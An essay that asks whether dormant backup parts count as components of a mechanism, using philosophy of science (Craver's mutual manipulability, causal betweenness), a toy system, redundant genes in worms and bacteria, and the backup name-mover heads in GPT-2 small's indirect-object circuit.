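# Whether dormant backup components belong to the mechanism they would replace

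## Mechanisms, components and backups

A dormant backup is a part that does little or nothing while a system runs normally, but takes over another part's job if that part fails. In *Robustness and Modularity*, Boone imagines an ordinary spark-ignition engine with a second carburettor, which automatically starts mixing fuel with air if the first one fails, so the engine keeps running. While the first carburettor is working, is the second one part of how the engine runs?

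There are reasons both to include and to exclude a car's spare carburettor from the mechanism that moves the car. Removing the spare while the first carburettor works would not affect how the car drives, so a mechanic could explain why the car moves without mentioning it and mislead nobody. But the spare is part of the fuel system, and if the first carburettor clogs, it will keep the engine running. Biologists face the same question when they disable a gene and see no change in the animal, as do researchers who study the insides of language models when they delete one part and another compensates. In both fields, the answer affects whether a list of the parts behind a behaviour counts as complete.

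### Mechanisms and their components

Since about 2000, philosophers of science have worked on the more general question of which parts of a thing belong in the explanation of what it does. Many now start from a deliberately minimal definition, found in the 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). A mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for that phenomenon. The phenomenon is the behaviour of the whole system that somebody wants to explain, such as a car's accelerating. A component is a part that belongs to the mechanism, and constitutive relevance is the relation that makes a part a component.

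In *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, Anderson uses a car to explain the views of Carl Craver, whose book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) shaped most of the later debate. If the phenomenon is acceleration, the engine, accelerator and fuel tank are components. The mudflaps and windscreen wipers are parts of the car but not components of the mechanism that makes it accelerate. The wipers presumably belong to another mechanism, which clears the windscreen. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a car has separate mechanisms for braking, propulsion, playing music and climate control.

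Whether a part is a component depends on which behaviour is in question. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), Craver, Glennan and Povich say that a worm has no mechanism as such, only mechanisms for the things it does. They also say that a stopped clock has components only in a derivative sense, because we first imagine the clock running and then ask which parts matter to that.

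The spare carburettor is hard to classify in the car example. Unlike a mudflap, it would help drive the car if the working carburettor failed, but unlike the fuel tank, it is doing nothing for the car now. The definition leaves the case open because "responsible for" can be read loosely or strictly, as the encyclopedia entry acknowledges.

### Testing whether a part is a component

Craver's own proposal was to look at how experimenters decide. His test, mutual manipulability, has three conditions, and a part that meets all of them counts as relevant to the behaviour of the system:

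1. The part is a part of the system.
2. "In the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", some change to the part's activity changes the system's behaviour.
3. In those same conditions, some change to the system's behaviour changes the part's activity.

The quoted clause matters a great deal for backups. Removing the spare carburettor stops the engine only if the first has already failed. To explain why this engine runs, we therefore have to decide whether the relevant conditions include an engine with a failed carburettor. A shorter wording from the same book, quoted by Kistler (2025) in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, omits the clause. It requires only that some ideal intervention on the part changes the whole, and that some ideal intervention on the whole changes the part.

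Craver took the notion of an ideal intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation. Such an intervention changes one thing and affects a second only through the first. Critics objected that a part's activity is included in the activity of the whole, so any change to the whole is already a change to some part, and nobody can change the whole separately and then observe how the part responds.

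Craver, Glennan and Povich agree that wholes and their parts do not cause one another, and they revise the test so that it no longer implies that they do. The experimenter now triggers the phenomenon's input and observes what happens between input and output. Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which reverses when something touches its head. A touch-sensitive neuron called ALML is a candidate component of the mechanism for reversing, and three experiments help test whether it is one. Experimenters can silence the neuron, touch the head and check whether the reversal fails or changes. They can stimulate the neuron directly and check whether the worm reverses. They can also touch the head and record from the neuron while the worm reverses.

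They also require that the activity the experimenter blocks or induces be of the same kind as the activity recorded in an ordinary reversal, and within an overlapping range. This rules out misleading combinations. For example, brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and driving ALML hard enough can kill the neuron, but brushing with a hair cannot.

Passing this revised test is sufficient evidence that a part is a component. Failing it does not by itself exclude a part, and Craver and colleagues illustrate why with kidneys. Each of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma alone. Normally both work. If a surgeon removes one, the other takes up the slack, and the measurement shows no change unless something puts the system under real strain. They count both kidneys as components all the same. (They make a similar allowance for rigid supports such as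 a bicycle's bottom bracket, which nobody can "stimulate" at all.)

*Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) describes a drawback of this tolerance. The 2021 test has no criterion for identifying non-components, so on its own it cannot show that an explanation lists all the components and only those. The 2007 book did have such a criterion: a part is irrelevant if changing it does not affect the whole and changing the whole does not affect it. This left cases undecided where only one of the two changes has an effect, but the book sometimes excluded parts in such cases anyway. For example, it excluded changes in blood flow from the mechanisms of cognitive tasks because preventing the extra flow would not prevent a person from doing the task. The same reasoning would exclude a kidney, a mistake the 2021 test avoids.

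Baumgartner and Casini consider this a serious failing because the original theory was meant to distinguish components from everything else. The immediate consequence for backups is more modest. If an experimenter removes a spare and sees no change, the result doesn't settle whether the spare is a component. Settling that requires an account of what relevance is.

### Lying between input and output

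Craver and colleagues explain relevance in terms of causal betweenness. A part is relevant to a phenomenon if its activity lies on the causal path between the phenomenon's input and output, so that the input helps produce the part's activity, which in turn helps produce the output. For example, a touch on the worm's head leads to firing in ALML, which leads through other neurons to the muscles and backward movement. The path may branch, rejoin and contain redundancies. On this view, experiments are only evidence of betweenness, so a kidney can be a component even if removing it reveals no effect, because both kidneys are active and the regulation of the plasma runs through both.

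A dormant backup is harder to place, because "between" has more than one meaning. Baumgartner and Casini distinguish a path reading from a process reading. A path runs from input to output through a part if some change in the input would affect the part and some change in the part would affect the output. A process also requires that, in some actual setting, the value the input gives the part is the value that makes a difference to the output. In an example they borrow, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold causes hair growth, so there is a path from the drug to hair growth. If the drug never lowers testosterone below the threshold, no process runs along that path.

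They also consider a looser reading that includes stable conditions unaffected by the input, but they object that without some restriction it would include gravity and oxygen.

Fuel could flow through a spare carburettor, but none does while the first one works. Whether that possibility is enough to make the spare a component of the mechanism may depend on whether the question is about a particular run of one engine or about how engines of that design run. Craver and colleagues speak of productive processes and develop their account for particular events, leaving its extension to general types as further work. That seems to favour asking about the particular run.

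Kistler objects to causal betweenness on other grounds, arguing that it cannot represent mechanisms with several levels, where components have components of their own, and that it leaves only chains of causes at some supposed bottom level. If he is right, the account needs a better treatment of how levels fit together, but that would not solve the problem of idle parts.

### A toy system

This example uses a system small enough to work out by hand, without the distracting details of real engines and organs. It has an input x, which is 0 or 1, three parts, and an output Y.

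- The primary component P passes the input on: P = x.
- The backup B supplies whatever P has failed to deliver: B = max(0, x − P).
- An inert part N does nothing: N = 0.
- The output is the sum: Y = P + B + N.

The phenomenon is that Y follows x. Removing a part means fixing its output at 0. When x = 0, all the values are 0 with or without removals, so removing a part can make a difference only when x = 1.

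| Removed | P | B | N | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| P and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing N as well changes none of these outputs. Removing P alone also leaves Y unchanged, which may be less expected. An experimenter who removed one part at a time and watched only Y would find no difference between the irrelevant N, the spare B and P, which produces the output in the intact system. Removing P and B together reduces Y to 0, which shows that at least one of them matters in a way that N does not. Inspecting the intact system then distinguishes P from B, since P is at 1 and B is at 0.

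Looking inside the system also distinguishes an idle spare from two parts working in parallel, like the kidneys. Suppose P and B each delivered half of the output when both were present, and all of it when alone. Y would be 1 with both, 1 without B, 1 without P and 0 without either. These are the same four outputs as before, so removing parts and recording only Y cannot distinguish the two arrangements. But in the parallel arrangement B would deliver half the output in the intact system, so it would be much easier to argue that B is a component.

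A system can also keep its behaviour by reorganising. Boone contrasts the spare carburettor with an engine whose spark plugs fail and which turns itself into a compression-ignition engine, with an internal refinery to make diesel from its petrol. He concedes that this sounds ridiculous for engines, but thinks something like it is rather common in biology. A spider that loses a leg walks badly at first, because motor patterns made for eight legs still control the remaining ones. Feedback then adjusts those patterns and the spider recovers. Reorganisation changes several of the system's causal relations, whereas a spare carburettor takes over the role of a similar part and can leave the other relations as they were.

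The toy system does not reorganise when P is lost, because B follows the same rule before and after, and only its value changes. The system would reorganise if N, which has no connection to x, acquired one after the loss of P. Anyone who knew B's rule could predict what B would do, but nothing about N beforehand would identify it as a backup. The difference also affects experiments, because an experimenter who suspects a backup can find it and remove it along with the primary component, but there may be no single part to remove when a whole system has rearranged itself.

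Boone distinguishes robustness from ordinary stability. A spark-ignition engine shows ordinary stability when it keeps running as its air-fuel ratio varies between roughly 8:1 and 18:1, because no part takes over from another. He reserves the word "robustness" for cases where a system maintains a function by some rearrangement after a disturbance, including a switch to a spare.

### Three possible answers

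While P is working, B may be a component of the mechanism by which Y follows x, as P is, even though B does nothing until P fails. It may instead be a component of a separate mechanism whose phenomenon is robustness, meaning that Y persists when P is gone. Or it may be a component of neither, and count only as a background condition that the explanation takes for granted or as an idle part that happens to lie inside the system. Few authors defend any of these positions by name. The positions are mostly implicit in how philosophers define components and in which parts experimenters list.

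## The backup heads found in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, drew up such a list of parts for one small behaviour of a language model. Eight of the 26 parts, as the paper describes them, do not normally do the job for which they are listed. Much of the later argument about backups in neural networks stems from these eight.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in a text and gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that word is to come next. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. At each position in the text, an attention head selects earlier positions to draw on ("attends to" them) and copies information from them to the current position, where later layers can use it. Researchers label heads by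 layer and number, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### The task and the circuit

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. They measured the model's logit difference, here the score it gives the right name minus the score it gives the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

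A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues claim that a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of the model's 144, does roughly this. They sort the heads into seven groups. Six of them are at work in the intact model, and information passes through them in approximately this order:

- Two previous-token heads record, at the word after the first "John", that the word before it was "John".
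- Three duplicate-token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first one and write down where it was.
- Four induction heads reach a similar result by a longer route. At the second "John" they look for a word that followed an earlier "John", using the record that the previous-token heads left there.
- Four S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") work at the last word, "to". They collect the signal that John is a repeat and pass it on, which steers the next group away from both Johns.
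- Three name movers, also at the last word, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises Mary's score.
- Two negative name movers do the reverse and lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being overconfident when it is wrong.

The seventh group is the eight backup name movers.

Wang and colleagues found the groups by working backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced only its direct contribution to the output, using the contribution it made when the same sentence contained three unrelated names. A large change in the logit difference showed that the head's direct contribution mattered. Replacing the contributions of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and the researchers called these heads name movers. Doing the same for heads 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it, and they called these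 negative name movers. They then looked for heads that influenced the name movers, then for heads that influenced those, and so on back to the start of the sentence.

Another test checked whether the name movers copy names by simulating what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time for name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

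### Removing the name movers

Nearly every group contained several heads doing similar work, which suggested that the search might have missed other copies. To check, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%. This surprised them, because it should have collapsed if no other heads could copy the name to the output.

Experimenters remove a head by replacing its output with something uninformative, which is called ablation. The simplest replacement is zero, but later parts of the network may depend on a head's usual average output, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They used mean ablation, replacing each output with its average over other sentences. Those sentences came from the same template but had three different names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Their average preserves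 information about the grammar but doesn't indicate that a name is repeated. An average over the ordinary task sentences would still carry that information, because a name occurs twice in all of them.

After removing the name movers, the researchers searched again for heads that directly affect the output. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. Some were S-inhibition heads, which were already part of the circuit. From the rest, the researchers kept the eight whose effect on the logit difference was above 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. They say the exact selection has little effect on the circuit's behavior.

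The eight are a mixed group. Wang and colleagues looked at what each head did before the name movers were removed and found four patterns:

| Heads | Behaviour in the intact model |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Much like name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to both names and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and favours the wrong name |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" |

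The paper describes head 9.7 inconsistently, in one place as copying the repeated name and in another as writing against it. So only half of the group resembles the spare carburettor, which is a second copy of the part it replaces.

The odd backup heads still help when the name movers are missing. Wang and colleagues ran the circuit with every head outside it ablated. Without the three name movers, the logit difference was 2.11. Ablating 10.10, 10.6, 10.2 and 10.1 in turn reduced it to 1.37. Also ablating 11.2 reduced it to 0.95, the largest step, although this head favours the wrong name in the intact model. Ablating 9.7 as well reduced it to 0.81. The size of each step depends on the order of ablation, so these numbers can't be used to rank the heads, but they show that the group's contribution is spread over several of them.

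Removing the name movers also made both negative name movers suppress the correct name less, and head 10.7 even began to promote it. Part of the recovery therefore came from this change, so the 5% figure doesn't measure the effect of the eight backups alone.

### Damage that exceeds the sum

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same heads again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, while developing a method for finding backups. They replaced the heads' outputs with zeros and used a single sentence template, so their numbers are not directly comparable with the 2022 ones. Their intact model had a logit difference of 2.57. The table gives the total reduction in this difference when each head in the group is ablated alone, and the reduction when the whole group is ablated at once.

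| Heads ablated | Separate reductions, summed | Reduction when ablated together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating the three name movers together caused a drop of only 0.28, about a ninth of the total. Ablating only the eight backups caused about the same drop. Ablating all eleven heads caused a drop of 1.30, 1.9 times the sum of the effects of ablating each head separately.

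That excess is expected if each group covers for the other. If eleven heads contributed independently, the loss from removing all of them would equal the sum of the losses from removing each one alone, and Gong and colleagues found roughly this for random sets of the same size. But the backups make up much of the loss when a name mover is removed, so its measured effect understates its contribution. Removing a backup has little effect because the name movers are still there. The work that either group could have done becomes measurable only when both are removed. The toy system in the previous section is the extreme case, because removing either part alone has no effect.

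The excess appears only when both groups are ablated. Within each group, ablating the heads together does slightly less damage than the sum of their individual effects, so these figures show no sign that the three name movers compensate for one another. Other researchers have since reproduced the general effect with the published groups of heads. *ObserverBench* (2026) uses it as a preliminary check that the ablations work properly.

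Parts that share the work, as kidneys do, would produce the same excess, so it does not show that the backups are dormant. Wang and colleagues also examined the intact model and concluded that the backups do not normally move the name to the output, though this does not settle how close to idle they are.

The model also has reserves beyond the eight backups. With all eleven heads ablated, the logit difference was still about 1.27, half of what it had been, and the model still preferred the right name 71% of the time. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, the eight backups' direct contribution to the logit difference rose by about 1.1. That of the other 133 heads rose by slightly more, about 1.2, mostly because their net contribution had been negative in the intact model.

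The negative name movers are among those 133 and may contribute considerably to the recovery. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) tested how well interactions between pairs of groups predict the effect of new ablations. The interaction between name movers and negative name movers was the most useful of the three tested. Gong and colleagues also identified likely backups with a different method that uses only the intact model. They found two heads, 11.1 and 11.6, that are not among the eight but do respond when the name movers are ablated.

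### Why the backups are on the list

Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the network responsible for some behaviour. This is close to the philosophers' definition of a mechanism, and is open to interpretation in the same way. They wanted their circuit to contain all the heads "used to perform the task", yet they included the backups, which they describe as not normally used.

Besides their 26-head circuit, Wang and colleagues tested a smaller one that leaves out the backups, the negative name movers and a few of the early heads. Run on its own, the smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. By that measure the smaller circuit was, if anything, better, so matching the intact model's performance was not the reason for including the backups.

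Their reason was that matching the intact model is not enough for a complete account. They argue for this with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits running side by side and gives the right answer if either of them does. A researcher who found only one circuit could reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly, but Wang and colleagues want an explanation to include both, "since these are both used in the model's computation". They therefore ask that a circuit keep behaving like the model when the same heads are removed from each. The smaller circuit fails this test badly when the name movers are removed, because only the full model has backups to replace them.

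The argument is convincing for the imaginary model, but both circuits in that model run all the time, like a pair of kidneys. A dormant backup is not used in the computation in the same sense. Extending the conclusion to dormant backups requires the further assumption that an explanation should also cover what the model would do if it were damaged. Wang and colleagues build that assumption into their test, but the two-circuit example doesn't establish it.

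Wang and colleagues took a similar approach when checking that the circuit contained nothing superfluous. They kept a head if it mattered once some set of other heads had been removed. The backups meet this criterion because they could remove the name movers first, though two of the backups (9.0 and 11.9) meet it only narrowly, with an effect of 0.04. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which analyses a different behaviour, calls this criterion weaker than its own because it allows other heads to be removed first. The case for including the backups would be much harder to make if a head had to matter in the otherwise intact model.

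### Three ways to draw the diagram

Nobody disputes that the eight heads exist or that they compensate. Those facts fit three different diagrams of how GPT-2 small finishes the sentence.

If the backups are components of the mechanism, its diagram is the one Wang and colleagues published, which shows all 26 heads in a single circuit with the backups beside the name movers at the end. Gong and colleagues draw a similar diagram but use a dashed line for the backups, which form a parallel branch.

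If the backups belong to a separate mechanism of robustness, there are two diagrams. One explains why the intact model outputs "Mary" and contains the other 18 heads. The other explains why the model still outputs "Mary" after losing its name movers. It would contain the backups and the earlier heads that supply them with information, so many heads would appear in both diagrams. The negative name movers would arguably belong in the second diagram too, since part of the recovery comes from them, and so would 11.1 and 11.6. Wang and colleagues did not compile their list of eight backups to answer this second question, but the warning in their introduction that "different model structure is found when some components are ablated" fits this view.

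If the backups are background conditions or idle parts, only the diagram with 18 heads remains, perhaps with a note that it describes an undamaged model. The backups would then join the many parts of GPT-2 small that the published circuit already leaves out. The most important of these are the blocks of ordinary neurons that follow the attention heads in each layer. Wang and colleagues left these blocks running in all their circuit experiments but did not count them as members. When they ablated every block after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which means the model favored the wrong name on average. They explain that they limited the circuit to attention heads because only those move information between words, and they left the blocks for later work. The published circuit still omits parts that the intact model cannot do the task without, while it includes eight heads whose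 removal lowered the logit difference by about an eighth in Gong and colleagues' measurements.

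## The view that a backup is a component of the mechanism

Wang and colleagues include the eight backup name movers in their list of parts, but their argument for doing so covers only parts that run all the time. Nobody seems to have made a full case for including dormant parts, so one has to be pieced together from work on causation, genetics and language models.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, comes closest to stating the conclusion. Mueller holds that the most accurate and complete picture of how a model produces a behaviour must include its redundant causes, and gives backup heads as an example of redundancy. Models may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others. If so, a method that always misses the second cause gives a list of causes that is both incomplete and biased against those kinds of information. This claim is about causes,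 though, and concluding that backups are components takes further argument.

### Causal relevance in the broad sense

Many philosophers hold that causes make a difference to their effects. Gene deletion experiments are awkward for this view, because biologists often delete a gene that they have good reason to think matters and see no change. Strand and Oftedal (2009) start from such experiments to develop an account of causation in *Functional Stability and Systems Level Causation*. In later work, they define causal relevance broadly enough to cover backups. X is causally relevant to Y if some change in X would change Y while we hold zero or more other variables fixed at some values, which need not be ones the system normally takes.

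In the toy system with the input x at 1, removing the backup B doesn't change the output Y while the primary P works. But if we hold P at 0, B keeps Y at 1, and removing B brings Y down to 0. So B is causally relevant to Y. P is also causally relevant to Y, because removing it brings Y down to 0 when we hold B at 0.

A component must also act between the input and the output. B can do this when P stays at 0. B then equals x, so changing x changes B, and changing B changes Y. This is roughly Craver's two-way test, applied to a system whose primary has failed. On the inclusion view, a part is a component if it passes such a test under some setting of the other parts.

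Strand and Oftedal's example comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*. GLH-1 and GLH-4 are related proteins in the worm's P granules, which are small bodies inside the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm. In 2000, Kathleen Kuznicki and colleagues silenced the genes for these proteins with RNA interference, a technique that reduces the amount of protein a gene produces. Strand and Oftedal report that silencing either gene alone had no detectable effect on egg formation, while silencing both produced 97% sterility, with egg cells missing and sperm defective. Each gene makes a difference when the other is silenced, so each is causally relevant in the broad sense.

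However, Kuznicki and colleagues also found that silencing GLH-1 alone caused sterility in the offspring of worms kept at 26 °C. In *Genetic analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans GLH family of P-granule proteins*, Spike, Meyer and colleagues (2008) later studied worms with deletions in these genes. They call GLH-1 the key member of the family because its loss alone causes sterility, mainly at raised temperatures. Loss of both GLH-1 and GLH-4 causes similar sterility at every temperature. The review *RNA Helicase Vasa as a Multifunctional Conservative Regulator of Gametogenesis in Eukaryotes* reports moderate fertility defects in worms that lack only GLH-4.

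The two genes still meet the broad definition, but GLH-4 is a poor example of a dormant part. *A family of C. elegans VASA homologs control Argonaute pathway specificity* reports that both proteins, when fluorescently tagged, appeared in the P granules. GLH-1 was abundant throughout the tissue that produces eggs and sperm, while GLH-4 appeared mostly in the region where cells undergo meiosis. The pair therefore looks more like two kidneys of unequal strength than like a carburettor and its spare. *Novel LOTUS-domain proteins are organizational hubs that recruit C. elegans Vasa* lists both proteins as components of P granules and says the granules have much "built-in redundancy". But a component of a granule is not necessarily a component of the mechanism for making eggs, and in any case both proteins are present in the intact worm.

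A further limit of the argument from broad relevance is that every backup is broadly relevant by definition. A part that could never affect the output, whatever happened to the primary, would not be a backup. People who deny that B is a component therefore already grant its broad relevance when they call it a backup. Strand and Oftedal also define a restricted kind of relevance, which holds the other variables at their normal values, and B lacks it. A defender of inclusion therefore needs a reason to think that the broad kind is enough.

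A different theory of components, which Craver and colleagues credit to Couch (2011) and Harbecke (2010), may support the inclusion view. On this theory, a component is a part that cannot produce the phenomenon alone but is needed within some collection of parts that can. In the toy system, B and the step that adds up the outputs are together enough to make Y follow x, whether or not P works, and the adding step is not enough without B. P belongs to a matching collection of its own. Any collection that works with N, the inert part, also works without it. So P and B count as components and N does not, as the inclusion view holds. Craver and colleagues find the idea appealing and think it may help with redundant mechanisms, but they add that someone would still have to combine it with their own account, which concerns particular events.

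### The same job, done in the same way

When the first carburettor fails and the second starts mixing fuel with air, the second is clearly a component of the mechanism that runs the engine. Yet its construction and connections are the same as they were a minute earlier. Boone says that such a part "plays the same causal role in the system" as the one it replaces, which is why the rest of the engine can carry on as before. Similarly, B in the toy system follows the rule max(0, x − P) both before and after P is lost. If B is a component only afterwards, its membership depends entirely on the state of another part.

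It would be a little odd, but not absurd, for a backup to become a component only when the original fails, without any change in the backup itself. A deputy becomes acting head of a department when the head resigns, without any change in the deputy. A spare wheel in the boot becomes one of the wheels that carry the car only when somebody bolts it on. A defender of the view that backups are components can reply that bolting on the wheel changes its connections, whereas a second carburettor is already connected to the fuel system. This reply answers the wheel example but not the deputy one. The argument from shared role makes it natural to count an already connected spare as a component, but it doesn't show that excluding the spare is mistaken.

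The view also fits only some of the parts that compensate. GLH-1 and GLH-4 are enzymes of the same family, and Spike and colleagues found that other proteins need the pair in order to associate properly with P granules, which is reasonable evidence of a shared role. But of the eight backups in GPT-2 small, only four behave much like name movers in the intact model, and head 11.2 favours the wrong name. It would be a stretch to say that 11.2 already has the name movers' role.

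The argument fails more clearly in bacteria. Edwards and Palsson (2000) examined the effect of blocking 48 reactions in *E. coli*'s sugar metabolism one at a time, and found only seven that the cell could not grow without. Blocking the enzyme G6PD, for example, closes the pathway that normally makes two-thirds of the cell's NADPH, a molecule it needs to build fats and nucleic acids. Growth stays almost normal because the cell makes more of another molecule, NADH, and converts it into NADPH. The substitute reactions achieve the same result through different chemistry, so they are not copies of the one they replace. Someone who wants to include them in the mechanism has to rely on broad relevance or on prediction.

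### Prediction and control

A researcher whose diagram of GPT-2 small shows the three name movers but no backups would wrongly expect ablating the name movers to remove most of the model's preference for the right name. Someone using the same diagram to suppress the behaviour would ablate the wrong set of heads. Gong and colleagues conclude that causal explanations of networks that repair themselves must account for the backups.

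Their method for finding backups supports this conclusion. They measured how much ablating each head changed the model's output, first in the intact model and then with the name movers removed, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. To check that the top-ranked heads compensate for the loss, they removed the name movers but froze those heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference then dropped sharply. They also added the selected heads to a circuit that lacked backups, and its incompleteness score, which compares the circuit with the full model under matching removals, fell from 0.47 to 0.24. The circuit with backups therefore predicts the damaged model's behavior better, though still imperfectly.

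They also prove that a researcher may be unable to get this information from the intact model. Their proof covers three measurements made on each part separately: its activity, the effect of a tiny change in its output, and the effect of removing it. A perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant part on all three. In the toy system, while P works, B and N both stay at 0, a small nudge to either changes Y by the same amount, and removing either has no effect, so a researcher has to remove P to tell them apart.

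Real backups are only slightly easier to find than that. Gong and colleagues scored several methods on how well they ranked the eight published backups above the other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best standard method that uses only the intact model scored 0.665, and their own method, which compares the two states, scored 0.941.

All this shows that an account of the model should include backups, but not where in the account they belong. If a driver keeps a can of petrol in the boot, knowing about the can helps to predict whether the car will finish its journey, but the can is not a component of the mechanism that makes the car accelerate. A defender will point out that somebody has to pour the petrol, whereas a backup head responds without help. That is true, but it makes the head a component because of its place in the network rather than its usefulness for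 prediction. Someone who left the head out of the mechanism could make all the same predictions by drawing a second diagram for the damaged model or writing a note under the first.

### "Primary or backup" as a single component

Strand and Oftedal suggest another way to handle redundancy, which is to describe the system more coarsely. Instead of one variable for each gene, they use a single variable that counts as present when at least one of the genes is present. The variable "GLH-1 or GLH-4" then makes an obvious difference to egg formation, because making it absent means removing both genes.

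The same approach works in the toy system. Let D stand for the combined output of P and B. D equals x as long as either part works, and 0 when both are gone. Removing D from the intact system changes Y from 1 to 0, even if nothing else is held fixed. D therefore passes the ordinary test that B fails, and B seems to belong to the mechanism as part of D, which plainly belongs to it. In GPT-2 small, the counterpart of D would be the name movers and their backups, treated as a single group. Removing the whole group does far more damage than removing either set alone.

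This description is sensible for someone who only wants to know whether the job gets done, but it is less help in deciding the status of B. D behaves identically if P and B each deliver half of the output, so the coarse description does not distinguish an idle spare from a working partner, and that distinction is what raised the question. D's own behaviour also has a mechanism, and while P works, P alone does the delivering. Whether B is a component of that mechanism is still just as unclear.

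Grouping can also admit irrelevant parts. A group made of P, B and N passes the test as easily as D does. To exclude N, we have to require, for each member of the group, that removing all the others would not be enough to stop the output. N fails this requirement because removing P and B is already enough. B meets it because Y survives the removal of P alone. But this only shows that B matters when P is gone, which is the argument from broad relevance again. The coarser component gives no independent reason to count B as part of the mechanism, and it obscures that question more than it answers it. Strand and Oftedal leave open whether such coarse variables correspond to real things.

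### Whether the circuit swells to the whole network

A rule is very easy to satisfy if it requires only that changing a part make some difference under some setting of the other parts. N does nothing in the toy system, however damaged the system is. But if an experimenter forces N to 1 instead of removing it, Y rises by 1, because the output is a sum that includes N. N is therefore causally relevant to Y under the broad definition. Attention heads are similar, since each adds its output to a running total that later layers read. A large enough artificial change to almost any head would probably alter the model's scores. If that were enough for membership, the circuit could include all 144 heads and much else.

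Mueller's advice for finding redundant causes has the same problem. Mueller recommends that researchers both ablate parts and inject high activity into them, and include a part in the mechanism if either change has the right effect. In the toy system, injecting activity into N while x is 0 produces an output of 1, so this procedure would include N.

Mueller recognises that a long list of components can include some that explain little. Mueller traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered sequence, and kept internal features that affect later ones even if they barely affect the output. The resulting circuit included useful features, such as those that detect increasing numbers, but also features that respond to numbers inside bracketed citations. Mueller doubts that the citation features help to explain the general behaviour. They were not backups, but a circuit that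 included every conceivable backup would have the same problem on a larger scale.

A defender might reply by limiting the contingencies. Experimenters could remove parts that do the job in the intact system, but could not remove other parts or force arbitrary values on any part. The candidate must then respond to the input and affect the output. N fails, because it stays at 0 whatever else is missing, while B passes after a single removal. The limit also makes the search feasible, because removing the known name movers takes only one experiment. Without it, there are about 10⁴³ ways to choose which of the other 143 heads in GPT-2 small to remove when testing any one head, and Mueller concedes that nobody can test every combination.

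Gong and colleagues have evidence that this restricted contingency is specific, and that the eight backup heads do not become important after just any comparable damage. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers on the damage their removal did to the task, the size of the resulting change in the output, and the depth of the heads in the network. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, their method ranked the published backups at only 0.40 on average, slightly worse than chance.

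That answers the objection that backups are an artefact of damaging the model, but it only partly answers the objection that including them makes the circuit too large. Removing a different set of components may reveal other backup heads, and a rule that allowed every such removal could still admit too many. Even a good ranking of likely backups doesn't provide a cutoff. Gong and colleagues scored 0.557 out of 1 on a stricter measure, which rewards a method for placing true backups at the top of its list. Backups may also have backups of their own. GPT-2 small still usually ranks the right name above the wrong one with all eleven heads removed, so other parts must be supporting the behaviour. A rule that permits removing only primary components would exclude any part that becomes important only once the backups are gone too, but it is hard to see why the first set of backups should count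 and the next should not. The defender can keep the circuit small only by choosing which failures matter, and that choice depends on the purpose of the explanation.

### Whether an idle part can be a working part

The other objection is simpler. The parts of a mechanism produce the phenomenon through their activities, and a dormant backup has no activity to contribute. The stopped clock that Craver and colleagues describe counts against it too. If we imagine the engine running in the ordinary way, as they would have us imagine the clock, the second carburettor is not among the parts that matter. (A defender could ask us to imagine the engine running on its spare, but then the spare is a component only in the borrowed sense in which a stopped clock has any.)

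The better reply is that being ready is different from doing nothing. B's output is 0 in the intact system because P equals x. If P delivered only 0.4, B would supply the other 0.6. N's output is also 0, but it would stay 0 whatever P did. A description of the intact system that treated B and N alike would therefore omit a real connection between P and B.

Craver and colleagues offer some support for this reply, since they count a bicycle's bottom bracket, the fixed housing in which the pedal spindle turns, as a component. They suggest that there may be more than one way to lie between a mechanism's input and its output. However, pedalling wouldn't move the bicycle without the bracket, whereas removing the spare carburettor makes no difference to an ordinary journey. The bracket therefore shows that a component can be passive, but not that it can be dispensable.

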